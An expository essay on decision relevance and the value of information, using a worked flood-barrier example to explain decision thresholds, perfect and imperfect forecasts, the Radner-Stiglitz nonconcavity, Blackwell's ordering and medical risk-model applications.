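# Decision Relevance as a Test for Whether AI Forecasts and Models Should Be Built

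## How information gets its value from a choice

A forecast or model is decision-relevant if at least one result it could give would change a choice. The idea comes from decision analysis, which developed in American business and engineering schools around 1960. Decision analysts break a hard choice into the options, the possible outcomes of each option, and how likely and how good or bad each outcome would be. They treat information as something a person buys with money or time, and which is worth buying only if some result might lead the buyer to act differently.

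The same standard can be used to decide what to build. In this debate, "model" loosely covers any forecast, risk score, projection or simulation, with or without machine learning. Hospitals and public agencies use prediction models, which are statistical or machine-learning rules that give each case a probability or a score. Climate scientists project future weather under assumed paths of emissions, forecasters put probabilities on when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability, and AI developers test new systems before release. All of this takes skilled labour, and someone who applies the test wants to know, before the work starts, which choice the finished product could change. Critics reply that much useful modelling was not done with a particular choice in mind. The calculation behind the test can be done by hand.

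### A barrier and a threshold

A town council must decide before winter whether to put up a flood barrier. The barrier costs 10 million dollars and would stop any flood. Without it, a flood would cost the town 25 million. The town's engineers put the chance of a flood this winter at 0.3. Sums in the rest of the example are in millions of dollars.

The council can build the barrier or not, and the winter can bring a flood or no flood. The expected value of an option is the average of its results under each outcome, weighted by probability. Every result here is a loss or zero, so the best option is the one with the smallest expected loss. Building costs 10 whether or not there is a flood. Not building costs 25 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7, an expected loss of 7.5, so the council should not build. Even if a flood comes and the decision looks terrible, it will have been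 the right one given what the council knew in autumn.

The expected loss from not building is 25 times the probability of a flood, so it equals the cost of building, 10, when that probability is 0.4. This is the council's decision threshold, the probability at which the best choice switches from one option to another. It equals the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection prevents, and it does not depend on anything about the river. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) complained that statisticians paid lip service to consequences while treating .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. Their own method puts the switch at the "breakeven value", where the two options are equally good.

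Weather forecasters call the same quantity the cost/loss ratio. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, explains that people who receive a probability and can choose their own threshold for acting do best to set it at their cost/loss ratio, so those with a lot to lose relative to the price of protection will act on a small chance. Roulston applied the same reasoning to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The villagers lose C in goods and services whenever they run up the hill, and L if a wolf gets into the flock. If the boy puts the chance of a wolf at p, the village's expected loss if he stays silent is pL, so he should shout only when pL is more than C.

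### What a perfect forecast is worth

Now let the council learn something before it chooses. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result rather than before, leaving out what the result costs:

$$\text{value of information} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[V(a)\mid r]\;-\;\max_a E[V(a)]$$

Here a is an option, V(a) is the value of that option, and r is a result the council might see, with probability P(r). To find the value of the information, the council takes the value of the best option under each possible result, averages these values weighted by P(r), and subtracts the value of the option that looks best today. The information has value only because the council can choose differently depending on the result, whereas today it must make one choice for every case.

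Suppose the result shows for certain whether a flood is coming. With probability 0.3 the council learns that one is, builds, and loses 10. With probability 0.7 it learns that there will be none and loses nothing. Its expected loss falls from 7.5 to 3. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 4.5, and no flood forecast can be worth more than that to this council this winter.

Raiffa and Schlaifer reached the same quantity by another road, through what they called opportunity loss: the gap between what a person got and what the best option would have brought, given how things turned out. If the council does not build and the flood comes, it loses 25 where it could have lost 10, a gap of 15. If no flood comes, the gap is zero. The expected gap is 0.3 times 15, or 4.5 again. So perfect information is worth exactly the expected regret of the choice the council would otherwise make,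 and three numbers are enough to find it before anyone has designed a model. (Raiffa and Schlaifer claimed no priority for any of this. They offered better than even money that any particular formula in their book was already in print somewhere.)

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, illustrated the idea in a short 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one unknown quantity for a fee. The most a person would pay the clairvoyant is also the most they should pay for any real study of that quantity. Howard compared this limit to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones.

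The clairvoyant may also reveal one unknown and leave the rest uncertain. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) call the value of this the expected value of partial perfect information in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a guide for health-care decision-makers from a task force of the professional society ISPOR. If the council has no firm quote for its barrier and the price is equally likely to be 8 or 12, learning the price is worth nothing, because both prices exceed the expected flood loss of 7.5 and the council would not build at either. If the price is equally likely to be 6 or 14, the average is still 10, so the council would not build without a quote. At 6, however, it would build and save 1.5. A firm quote is then worth half of 1.5, or 0.75.

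### Forecasts that are sometimes wrong

Real models make mistakes. The expected value of sample information is the value of a particular imperfect study, forecast or model. To calculate it, the council also has to work out how much each result should change its probability estimate.

A river model that uses upstream gauges might warn in 80% of the winters that bring a flood and in 20% of those that do not. Out of 100 winters like this one, 30 bring floods and 70 do not, so the model warns in 24 of the 30 and in 14 of the 70. By Bayes' rule, the chance of flood after a warning is 24/38, or 0.63. Of the 62 winters without a warning, 6 bring floods, a chance of about 0.10. The threshold of 0.4 lies between these two probabilities, so the council should build after a warning and not otherwise. Paying 10 for a barrier in 38% of winters costs 3.8 on average, and unprotected floods in 6% of winters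 add 1.5. The total is 5.3, compared with 7.5 without the model, so the model is worth 2.2, about half of what perfect information would be worth.

Raiffa and Schlaifer separated two tasks that this calculation combines. They used "terminal analysis" for choosing an option once a result is in hand, and "preposterior analysis" for working out, before any result exists, what a study would be worth. Preposterior analysis does the terminal analysis for every result the study might give and averages over them. Someone deciding whether to commission a model is always doing preposterior analysis. They can do it without seeing any output from the model, but they need a fair idea of how often the model would be wrong, and in which direction.

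A cheaper rainfall model warns in 50% of flood winters and 40% of the others. In 100 winters it warns 43 times, 15 of them before a flood, and gives no warning 57 times, also with 15 floods. The chance of flood is therefore 0.35 after a warning and 0.26 without one. The model is informative, since a flood is about a third more likely after a warning, and given enough winters a statistician would detect the difference. But both probabilities are under 0.4, so the council leaves the barrier unbuilt in either case and the model is worth nothing to it.

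The rainfall model can also do harm. If the council feels bound to build whenever the model gives a warning, it builds 43 barriers and suffers 15 floods per 100 winters. Its expected loss is then 8.05, which is 0.55 worse than with no model. The formula gives the model a value of zero because it assumes that the council will ignore a warning too weak to act on. Theorems about free information also assume that the decision-maker is free to ignore it.

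That zero value also depends on what else the council can consult. Suppose it has two models as weak as the rainfall model, with independent errors. When both warn, the chance of flood is 0.401, just over the threshold, and the pair is worth 0.005. Three such models are together worth about 0.11. Evaluating models one at a time can therefore undervalue them, because a model that is worthless alone can be useful in a set.

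### Accuracy and value

A more accurate model can be worth less to the council. The river model, which is right in 80% of winters, ranks above the rainfall model, which is right in 57%, on both accuracy and value. But a forecast of "no flood" every autumn would be right 70% of the time and would be useless. A snowmelt model that warns in 40% of flood winters and 2% of other winters would be right in 80.6% of winters, slightly more often than the river model, yet it would be worth 1.66 to the council, a quarter less than the river model.

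This is because the percentage of correct calls counts every mistake equally, while a missed flood causes the council an avoidable loss of 15 and a needless barrier costs it 10. In 100 winters, the river model misses 6 floods and raises 14 false alarms. The snowmelt model misses 18 floods and raises between one and two false alarms, so it makes slightly fewer mistakes, but most of them are the more expensive kind.

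Howard's 1966 paper began with a complaint about information theory. Claude Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard thought that no measure based on probabilities alone could describe why uncertainty matters to someone with a decision to make.

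Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of uncertainty about the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range for the cost, yet learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard attributed this difference to control. If the company knows the rival bid, it can win the contract by bidding just under it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost helps it avoid bids that would lose money, but it still has to guess whether it will win.

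Learning both quantities is worth 29/96, which is more than the two values added together.

### The price of the information

None of these values includes the cost of the study. Subtracting that cost gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer called the expected net gain of sampling, which health economists call the expected net benefit of sampling. The river model is worth 2.2 to the council. If it costs 3 to build and run, the council should not commission it, even though a warning from it would change what the council does. Decision relevance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a model to be worth paying for.

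The model costs 3 and is worth 2.2 per winter, so it would cover its cost if the town used it for two winters, or if two towns in this position shared it. Arguments over whether a model was worth its cost are often about how many decisions to spread that cost over.

The council can apply the ceiling of 4.5 before it knows anything about the model. Any forecast of this winter's flood that costs more than 4.5 is not worth buying, however good it is. The ceiling drops as the council learns more. Once it has the river model, its remaining expected regret is 2.3 (0.9 from missed floods and 1.4 from needless barriers), so a further model priced at 2.5 is not worth buying, whatever its quality. Raiffa and Schlaifer used this shrinking ceiling to narrow the range of sample sizes worth examining.

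Fenwick and colleagues point out that, besides the money spent on a clinical trial, analysts should count what participants who do not benefit from the study give up. A health system that holds back a new treatment until better evidence arrives also has to weigh the gain from a better-informed choice against what patients lose in the meantime. Similarly, a council whose flood model will be ready in spring cannot use it to prepare for this winter.

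Health care analysts do this calculation formally, for example to rank research proposals by expected return. Even there, Fenwick and colleagues reported in 2020 that academic journals were publishing more of these analyses but that their use in real decisions remained limited. They attributed this partly to a perception that the method is complex and hard to interpret, and partly to a shortage of people able to use it.

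### One model, several users

A forecast's value depends on the user because the threshold does. Suppose four towns on the same river each face a 0.3 chance of flood and can build the same barrier at a cost of 10. They differ only in how much a flood would cost them. The value of each forecast to each town is as follows.

| Forecast | Winters called correctly | Flood costs 12 | Flood costs 25 | Flood costs 33.3 | Flood costs 200 |
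|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.6 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| River model | 80% | 0 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Snowmelt model | 80.6% | 0.10 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Rainfall model | 57% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The town with 12 at stake has a threshold of 0.83. A river warning raises the chance of flood only to 0.63, so the town never builds in response to one. A snowmelt warning, though rare, raises the chance to 0.90, which is just enough for the town to build. The town with 200 at stake has a threshold of 0.05. The chance of flood is still 0.10 when the river model gives no warning, so this town always builds. The rainfall model had no value to the original council but is worth 0.7 to the town with 33.3 at stake.

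That town gets the most from the river model because its cost/loss ratio equals the usual frequency of floods, 0.3. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes in its guidance on checking forecasts that a forecast's relative value (its value as a share of what a perfect forecast would bring) is greatest for such a user. Without a forecast, the town is indifferent between building and not building, so even a weak forecast can change its decision. For this town, relative value equals the rate of warnings in flood years minus the rate in other years. With the river model that is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6, and 0.6 of the perfect forecast's value of 7 is the 4.2 in the table.

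A model's value depends on the form of its output as well as its quality. The river model gives only a yes or no, so someone else has already decided how much evidence justifies a warning. NOAA contrasts a single forecast, whose user can act only when it predicts the event, with an ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts in which the share that predict the event serves as a probability. Users of an ensemble can each choose how high the probability must be before they act.

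Users also differ in the options they have. Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted that every analysis starts with a purely intuitive selection of the options that seem worth considering, and the formula only values information relative to that list. Suppose the original council could also use a portable barrier that costs 5 and cuts flood damage from 25 to 9. At a flood chance of 0.3, the barrier's expected loss is 7.7, so the council would still do nothing. After a rainfall warning, when the chance is 0.35, the barrier becomes the best option, so the same rainfall model goes from worthless to worth 0.25.

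Users also differ in their attitudes to risk. Richardson, in *Predictability and Economic Value*, names two apparent deficiencies of the cost-loss model: it assumes that users can express consequences as numbers, and that they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. Raiffa and Schlaifer had partial answers to both. Consequences can be measured in units other than money. The director of a clinic choosing between an old drug and a new one might count patients cured, and measure the cost of further experiment in the same unit. A council that would be ruined by a loss of 25 can enter a larger number for the flood. If it treats the flood as a loss of 33.3, its threshold falls to 0.3 and the rainfall model starts to matter.

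Rough numbers are often enough to judge decision relevance. The river model can change the decision of any town that would lose between about 16 and 103 in a flood. A council that knows only that its loss would be between 20 and 90 can therefore tell that the model is relevant to its decision, but it needs a better estimate to work out how much the model is worth.

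## The case for building only what could change a decision

The strict view turns the arithmetic of the flood barrier into a general rule. Anyone commissioning a model must first say which decision it is for, and nobody should build it if no plausible result would change that decision. Professional modelers have held versions of this view for decades. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, counted a model as successful only if the client used it and got back many times what it had cost. Agosta and Horton (2023), in *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling*, complain that data science projects usually start from whatever data are available. They ask "what is the point?" if a model has no identified action behind it.

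As a procedure, the test goes like this:

1. Name who will choose, and the date by which they have to.
2. List the options open to them, including doing nothing.
3. Find the decision threshold, which may be a probability, a price or a quantity.
4. Write down the current estimate and the results the model could plausibly give.
5. Ask whether any of those results would carry the estimate over the threshold. If none would, stop.
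6. Work out the expected gain from seeing the result, and build only if that gain exceeds the full cost, including the cost of waiting.

The council's rainfall model fails step 5. The river model, priced at 3 for one winter's use, passes step 5 but fails step 6. A perfect flood model that will be ready in spring fails because it comes too late for the decision.

The first three steps need no statistics, but a lot goes wrong in them. Agosta and Horton describe software that scores sales prospects by their "propensity" to buy. Salespeople could not tell whether a high score meant that the sale would go through without them or that the customer deserved more of their time. The model predicted sales without accounting for how much effort the salespeople put in, which was what they had to decide.

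Agosta and Horton give the example of a factory in which only 2% of widgets are good. Selling a good one earns 50 and selling a bad one loses 70, so without a model the factory should sell nothing. A classifier makes money only if its pass rate for good widgets is at least 69 times its pass rate for bad ones, because the factory has 49 bad widgets for every good one and loses more on a bad one than it earns on a good one. Agosta and Horton compare a one-feature rule with a more elaborate machine-learning model, and both barely meet this threshold. The machine-learning model earns slightly more, before subtracting the cost of building and running it.

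### Close calls

*The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis* (Nickerson and Boyd, 1980) provided much of the theory for the strict view by treating a model as one more source of information. Nickerson and Boyd defined the expected value of modelling as the increase in the expected value of the outcome from using the model's information. The result they considered most useful in practice was that, under certain conditions, modelling has the highest expected value when the options look equally good beforehand.

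It is easy to see why. Let D be how much better off the council would be with the barrier than without it. Learning D exactly is worth

$$E[\max(D,0)] - \max(E[D],0)$$

If the average of D is far above zero, nearly everything the council could learn would confirm that it should build, and the two terms are almost equal. The same holds, with the options reversed, if the average is far below zero. If the average changes but the distribution around it does not, the difference between the terms is greatest when the average is zero and the council has no preference.

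The flood example shows the same pattern if the engineers' starting estimate varies and everything else stays as it was (a barrier at 10, a flood loss of 25, a threshold of 0.4):

| Chance of flood before modelling | Perfect forecast | River model | Rainfall model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

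A modeller looking for useful work should look for decisions where the options are closely matched. A model adds little when the answer is already obvious, even if the stakes are enormous and the decision gets a lot of attention.

For a forecast to be useful, the options have to be close on average and also likely to differ in value once the council knows more. If two contractors offer the council the same barrier at the same price, no flood forecast would help it choose between them.

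### Why a little information is often worth nothing

The zeros in the table illustrate a more general result. A flood model that is right equally often in flood winters and dry ones can range from a coin toss (50%) to a perfect forecast (100%). If the chance of flood is 0.3 before the forecast, a model that is right in a share r of winters is worth 11.5r − 7 to the council when r is above about 0.61, and nothing when r is lower. Money spent improving a model from 50% to 61% is therefore wasted unless someone spends more to improve it further.

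Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that the first small amount of information often has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and its conditions. The theorem assumes that the world can be in finitely many states and that the study can give finitely many results. The chance of each result must vary smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. There must also be a best choice that is the same for every result when the study is uninformative, and that changes only gradually as the study starts to inform. Since information that is ever useful must become valuable at some point, its returns increase over some range, unlike those of most things people buy.

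According to Chade and Schlee, buyers will not buy small quantities of information, and as the price falls their demand jumps from nothing to a lot. Suppose the council pays 0.06 for each percentage point of accuracy above a coin toss. A model that is right 65% of the time costs 0.9 and is worth about 0.5, while one that is right 80% of the time costs 1.8 and is worth 2.2. A council with only 0.9 to spend should therefore buy nothing, but one with 1.8 should spend all of it. For someone with a small budget and one yes-or-no decision, a cheap, weak model can easily be worse value than either a good model or no model.

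The theorem doesn't always hold, which matters to anyone thinking of building something cheap. It can fail when the decision-maker starts out indifferent between the options. At a flood chance of 0.4, the same series of models is worth 12r − 6, which is positive for any model better than a coin toss. It can also fail when a small outlay buys an occasional result that moves beliefs a long way. A gauge that catches only 5% of floods but never gives a false alarm is worth 0.225 to the original council, more than the rainfall model, because a warning from it means a flood is certain.

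Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, fixes the amount of information, measured for instance by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, and compares the best and worst forms it could take for a given decision. In the best form, the first unit always has positive value and each further unit adds no more than the one before. In the worst form, the first unit is almost always worthless. This is a good argument for starting from the decision, since a small study can be counted on to help only if it is designed around the choice. It also weakens the case for dismissing small models as a class. However, De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the information alone under which the first unit is worth nothing to anyone, whatever they are deciding.

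De Lara and Gossner (2019) make step 5 exact in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. Information has positive value if and only if it might move the decision-maker's beliefs to a point where an option that is best now stops being best. In their example, one option pays 2 in either state of the world, another pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, and a third pays nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second. The safe option is best as long as the chance of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. Someone who starts at 1/2 can learn a good deal and still have no reason to change course, provided their estimate stays in that range.

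Their analysis also shows that thresholds don't fit every decision. If the decision-maker can adjust the choice by degrees, as when a council sets the height of a barrier, almost any news changes the best choice a little. For small changes in belief, the value of the news is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Almost every model then passes step 5, so we have to compare a model's gain with its cost to tell whether it is worth building.

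### Which uncertainties matter

The test also ranks the uncertainties inside a model, often in a different order from the one modellers normally produce. An ordinary sensitivity analysis ranks inputs by how much they move the output. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, instead rank them by how much better someone would choose if they knew an input exactly, which is the expected value of partial perfect information for that input.

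Straub and colleagues' clearest case is the search for a place to bury Switzerland's nuclear waste. Nagra, the agency responsible, had narrowed the choice to three regions. One of its 13 criteria was erosion, which experts assessed by the probability that the repository would lie exposed within a million years. At all three sites, that probability is markedly higher if the rock is rising faster. Studying the rate of uplift would therefore be the first step towards a better estimate, but it would not change which site is best, because Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability of exposure at every plausible rate. The information value of the uplift rate is therefore zero. The same is true of uplift combined with the base level of erosion, and of every other uncertain input. They conclude that the model is good enough for its purpose and that more data would not change the decision.

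That conclusion is about choosing among three sites on one criterion, and Straub and colleagues say their analysis does not reproduce the real selection procedure. If the Swiss could also reject all three sites, or dig deeper, the rate of uplift might matter a great deal.

Their other case concerns a flood detention basin on the Bavarian Danube. Over a century, the basin would avert an expected 48.5 million euros of damage at a cost of 41.8 million, so current knowledge favours building it. Perfect knowledge of the indirect damage from floods, such as lost business, would be worth at most 215,000 euros, and perfect knowledge of the height of the dike crests would be worth 200 euros. These figures assume a discount rate of 2% a year. At 1%, the basin's expected net gain rises to 27.7 million euros, and the value of learning any of the uncertain inputs falls to practically nothing. The values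 peak at about 2.5%, where the basin barely breaks even, which is consistent with Nickerson and Boyd's result. The standard sensitivity measure, the share of the variation in the output that traces to each input, does not change with the discount rate. The decision is hypothetical and the model unfinished, but the example shows that a judgement about how to weigh future losses against present ones can determine whether hydrological research is worth doing.

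Straub and colleagues also show that the value of perfect foresight, which step 6 would otherwise use as its ceiling, is too high a limit on what a proposed model could be worth. In an invented example with three possible protection systems, knowing everything, including the highest load that will ever strike the system, would be worth 2.3 million euros. No study can reveal that load in advance, and counting only what research could in principle find out lowers the ceiling to 0.92 million euros.

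The value of information also depends on the options available. In the example, exact knowledge of what a failure would cost is worth 2,000 euros if the designer has to pick one of the three systems, and 61,000 euros if the designer can set the strength at any level.

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant, has the most striking evidence that people do not rank uncertainties this way on their own. His book *How to Measure Anything* reports on about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables. Further information about the vast majority of these variables had no value. Clients had routinely never measured the few that were worth measuring, and had spent most effort on variables of little or no value. One British insurer employed three or four people full time to estimate the complexity of its software projects. Over more than 300 projects, their estimates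 were on average no closer to the effort required than the project managers' first guesses. Hubbard calls this pattern the measurement inversion. He found it again in another 40 projects, and Analytics (2014), a magazine for practitioners, put his firm's total at more than 80 major decision analyses with consistent results. All of this evidence comes from one firm's clients, and companies that hire a measurement consultant may be worse than most at choosing what to measure.

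### When a medical model needs more data

Researchers have applied the test to prediction models most directly in medicine. A team that has fitted a risk model to some patients must decide whether to test it elsewhere, drop it, or collect more data. Sample-size rules normally base this decision on how precise the predictions are. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, instead ask how much patients lose because the model is imprecise.

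They measure the loss in net benefit, which is the share of patients the model correctly flags minus a penalty times the share it wrongly flags. The penalty is z/(1 − z), where z is the treatment threshold. Suppose doctors would treat heart-attack patients aggressively if the chance of death within 30 days were above 2%, and would be undecided at exactly 2%. They are in effect counting one correct flag as worth 49 false alarms.

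Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model to a random 1,000 of the 40,830 heart-attack patients in the GUSTO-I trial. Per 10,000 patients, treating everyone aggressively has a net benefit equivalent to correctly flagging 478 of them. Using the model raises that by 6, to 484. The best possible model with the same predictors would reach 489, so the small sample accounts for a loss of 5. With all 40,830 patients, that loss is close to zero. The researchers also estimate a 27% chance that the model fitted to 1,000 patients is no better than a blanket policy.

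In *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024) estimated the value of collecting a further sample of a given size. They started from 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, used a risk threshold of 1%, and scaled the results to the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year. Perfect knowledge of the right model would be worth 89 more correct flags a year. Data on another 1,000 patients would bring 39 of those, and data on another 16,000 would bring 82. A conventional sample-size rule recommended 2,013 patients, where the gains were still rising steeply.

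The first extra patients are the most valuable here, whereas the council's first gains in accuracy were worth nothing because it makes only one decision and its estimate is some way below the threshold. American hospitals make 800,000 treatment decisions, and there are always some patients whose predicted risk is so close to 1% that a small correction changes their treatment. Radner and Stiglitz's warning about small amounts of information therefore applies less to a model that serves many people with different risks, or many towns with different stakes, than to one built for a single choice.

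Correctly flagging a patient saves a life only if the doctor acts on the score and the treatment works, and the calculations assume both. Whether doctors use such models at all is a separate question. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also advise caution with black-box machine learning, because the method assumes that the form of the model is roughly right.

Once a model is finished, the question is whether it does more good than harm in a new population, rather than what the right model is. Safari and colleagues note that researchers have recently used the same principle to work out the value of validation data.

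Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that whether to adopt a model and whether to study it further are separate decisions only if adoption can be reversed at no cost. In that case, the team should adopt whatever has the highest expected net benefit today, and collect more data if the data are worth their cost. But a hospital that has rewritten its guidelines and built a score into its electronic records loses that investment if later data show that the score is useless, so it has a reason to wait for the data first.

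### Does the method pass its own test?

An analysis of the value of information is itself a model and costs money, so its advocates ought to be able to point to decisions it has changed, but they can point to fewer than one might expect. The ISPOR task force found that even in health care, the method has had limited use in real decisions. Straub and colleagues say that engineers and environmental scientists have given measures of decision sensitivity little attention since the late 1990s. They find this surprising because most models in those fields exist to support decisions.

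Published examples are often demonstrations. The Danube decision is hypothetical, and the Swiss calculation supported one part of an assessment but did not determine the site. The heart-attack studies reuse data from a trial published in 1993, with thresholds the researchers picked as examples. These cases show that the calculation is feasible and its results sometimes surprising, but not that anyone acted differently because of it. Hubbard's record is better evidence of use, because clients paid for the analyses and had real investments to approve. But the measurement inversion describes what clients had been measuring, not how much their decisions improved afterwards.

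Advocates can reply that most of the benefit comes from asking the question, and that the calculation is optional. Hubbard's work for the US Department of Veterans Affairs supports this. The department had seven proposed computer-security projects and wanted to know which were justified. He began by asking what people there meant by "IT security", why it mattered to them, and what they would see if it improved. Nobody had thought this through, but under questioning they defined it as fewer virus attacks, break-ins and disasters, all of which had costs the department could name, such as lost working hours and legal liability. The department needed these answers before it could decide what to measure, and it got them before anyone had calculated the value of any information.

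An actuary writing for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2020) began Hubbard's book as a sceptic and came away with the habit of asking people who request data what decision it is for. In *We've Been Thinking About Measurement All Wrong*, a reviewer who uses the book's methods is confident that foundations and government agencies would do better by applying its principles, even if they seldom modelled a decision explicitly. The reviewer also found that the full method usually needed a lot of simplifying before clients would accept it. Both writers like the approach, and neither compares organisations that ask what decision the data is for with those that don't. The benefit is still plausible, and asking takes little effort.

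There are also options between just asking the question and doing a full analysis. Calculating the ceiling in the flood example took three numbers. *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes ways to estimate the value of a clinical study without a full decision model. And if most uncertainties have an information value of zero, as Hubbard found, a rough calculation will be enough to rule most of them out.

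The informal question has weaknesses that the calculation partly guards against. For example, people can easily invent a decision that a model might affect. Almost any model could "inform policy", so the question rules out few models unless the decision-maker names the options, and the threshold for choosing between them, before seeing any results.

Overconfidence is harder to spot. Step 4 relies on someone's sense of which results are plausible, and Hubbard notes that in some studies people's 90% ranges contained the true value only half the time. Someone whose ranges are too narrow will conclude that no result could cross the threshold, and will reject studies worth doing. A council that is sure its barrier will cost between 9 and 11 won't seek a firm quote, and may choose wrongly if the true price is as likely to be 6 as 14. Hubbard therefore uses practice questions and imaginary bets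 to train his clients' experts to give realistic ranges before he calculates the value of measuring anything.

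## The case for models that serve no named decision

To apply the six steps, a builder has to know who will use the model, what options they will have and roughly what results to expect. Often nobody knows this when the work starts. A council that installs river gauges to decide about this winter's barrier is also starting a record that later engineers may use to site a bridge. The case for building without a named decision draws on decision theory, the economics of irreversible choices, and studies of what officials do with research. Some people also hold that knowledge is worth having even if nobody ever acts on it.

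### Free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on who the jockey is, when each can be correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that a person who maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his argument step by step.

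The proof is short. Let a* be the option that looks best today. Its expected value today is the average of its expected values after each possible result:

$$E[V(a^*)] = \sum_r P(r)\,E[V(a^*)\mid r]$$

After any result r, the person can still choose a*, or switch to something better, so

$$\max_a E[V(a)\mid r] \;\ge\; E[V(a^*)\mid r]$$

Averaging the second line over all results shows that the value of information is never negative. It is zero only if a* is still a best choice after every result.

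That last condition is the decision-relevance test, so the theorem gives no reason to pay for a model that cannot change a choice. It better supports consulting models that already exist. Good treated looking up one's own records as an observation like any other, worth making as long as it costs next to nothing. By the same reasoning, a council should consult a flood model that someone else has paid for, even if it probably won't change the council's decision.

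A later extension of Good's theorem gives critics of the test more support. Step 4 is to list the results the model could plausibly give, but in exploratory work the modeller may have no idea what they are. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that Good's result holds even for learning that nobody can describe beforehand, including insight gained just by thinking a problem over. The person's present probabilities only have to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold afterwards, which means they must regard the coming change in their beliefs as learning rather than, say, brainwashing. So the expected value of exploratory modelling, before costs, is not negative, but the theorem doesn't show how large it is, and the council needs a figure to compare with the price.

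(Good was not the first to get there. Skyrms found two manuscript pages in which Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician whom the Gestapo murdered in 1942, published a closely related argument in 1931.)

### One source for every user

The mathematician David Blackwell compared two sources of information without specifying what they would be used for. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a statistician can use it to achieve any set of expected losses that the other allows. If someone could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the first one's results, without knowing the truth, then the first is at least as good for everybody, since any user could add the noise themselves. Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two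 possible states of the world, such as flood and no flood. Others extended this to more states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to experiments with infinitely many.

The town's engineers can use this to rank the river model and the rainfall model before they have met any users. Suppose they pass on a random 53% of the river model's warnings and issue a warning in a random 37% of the winters when it gives none. This scrambled version warns in 50% of flood winters and 40% of the others, which are the rainfall model's error rates. So no town can do better with the rainfall model than with the river model, whatever its losses, options or attitude to risk.

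The engineers cannot use Blackwell's ordering to rank the river model against the snowmelt model, because adding noise to either one cannot produce the other. The town with 12 at stake gained only from the snowmelt model, while the town with 25 at stake gained more from the river model. Most pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Comparing the total information in each does not help, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, because only the information relevant to the decision matters. When two equally expensive models can be ranked, a builder can use the ordering to choose between them. It cannot be used to decide whether to build a model, because it ignores price and ranks every source at least as high as no source.

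Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider a forecaster who publishes a probability every day without knowing the users' stakes. They compare each user's results with what that user would have got from a constant forecast of the event's long-run frequency. They prove that aiming for a good result on one accuracy score does not guarantee that every user will do about as well as with the constant forecast.

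The flood example shows how this can happen. A forecaster gives the council a 42% chance of flood in half of all winters and 22% in the rest. Floods come in 38% of the winters with the high forecast and 22% of the others. The forecaster's Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) is 0.204, compared with 0.210 for announcing 30% every year. But the council builds when the chance of flood is above 40%, so it builds in every winter with the high forecast, even though the true chance of 38% is slightly too low to justify it. This leaves the council 0.25 a winter worse off than if it had ignored the forecasts.

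A calibrated forecaster, whose 42% forecasts come true 42% of the time, protects every user from this in the long run. Kleinberg and colleagues also found a weaker condition that gives the same protection and is easier to meet. With their method, a user's total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so the shortfall per forecast shrinks toward zero. However, announcing 30% every year would satisfy both conditions perfectly and help nobody. The guarantee rules out one kind of harm, but a builder still has to show that the forecasts help.

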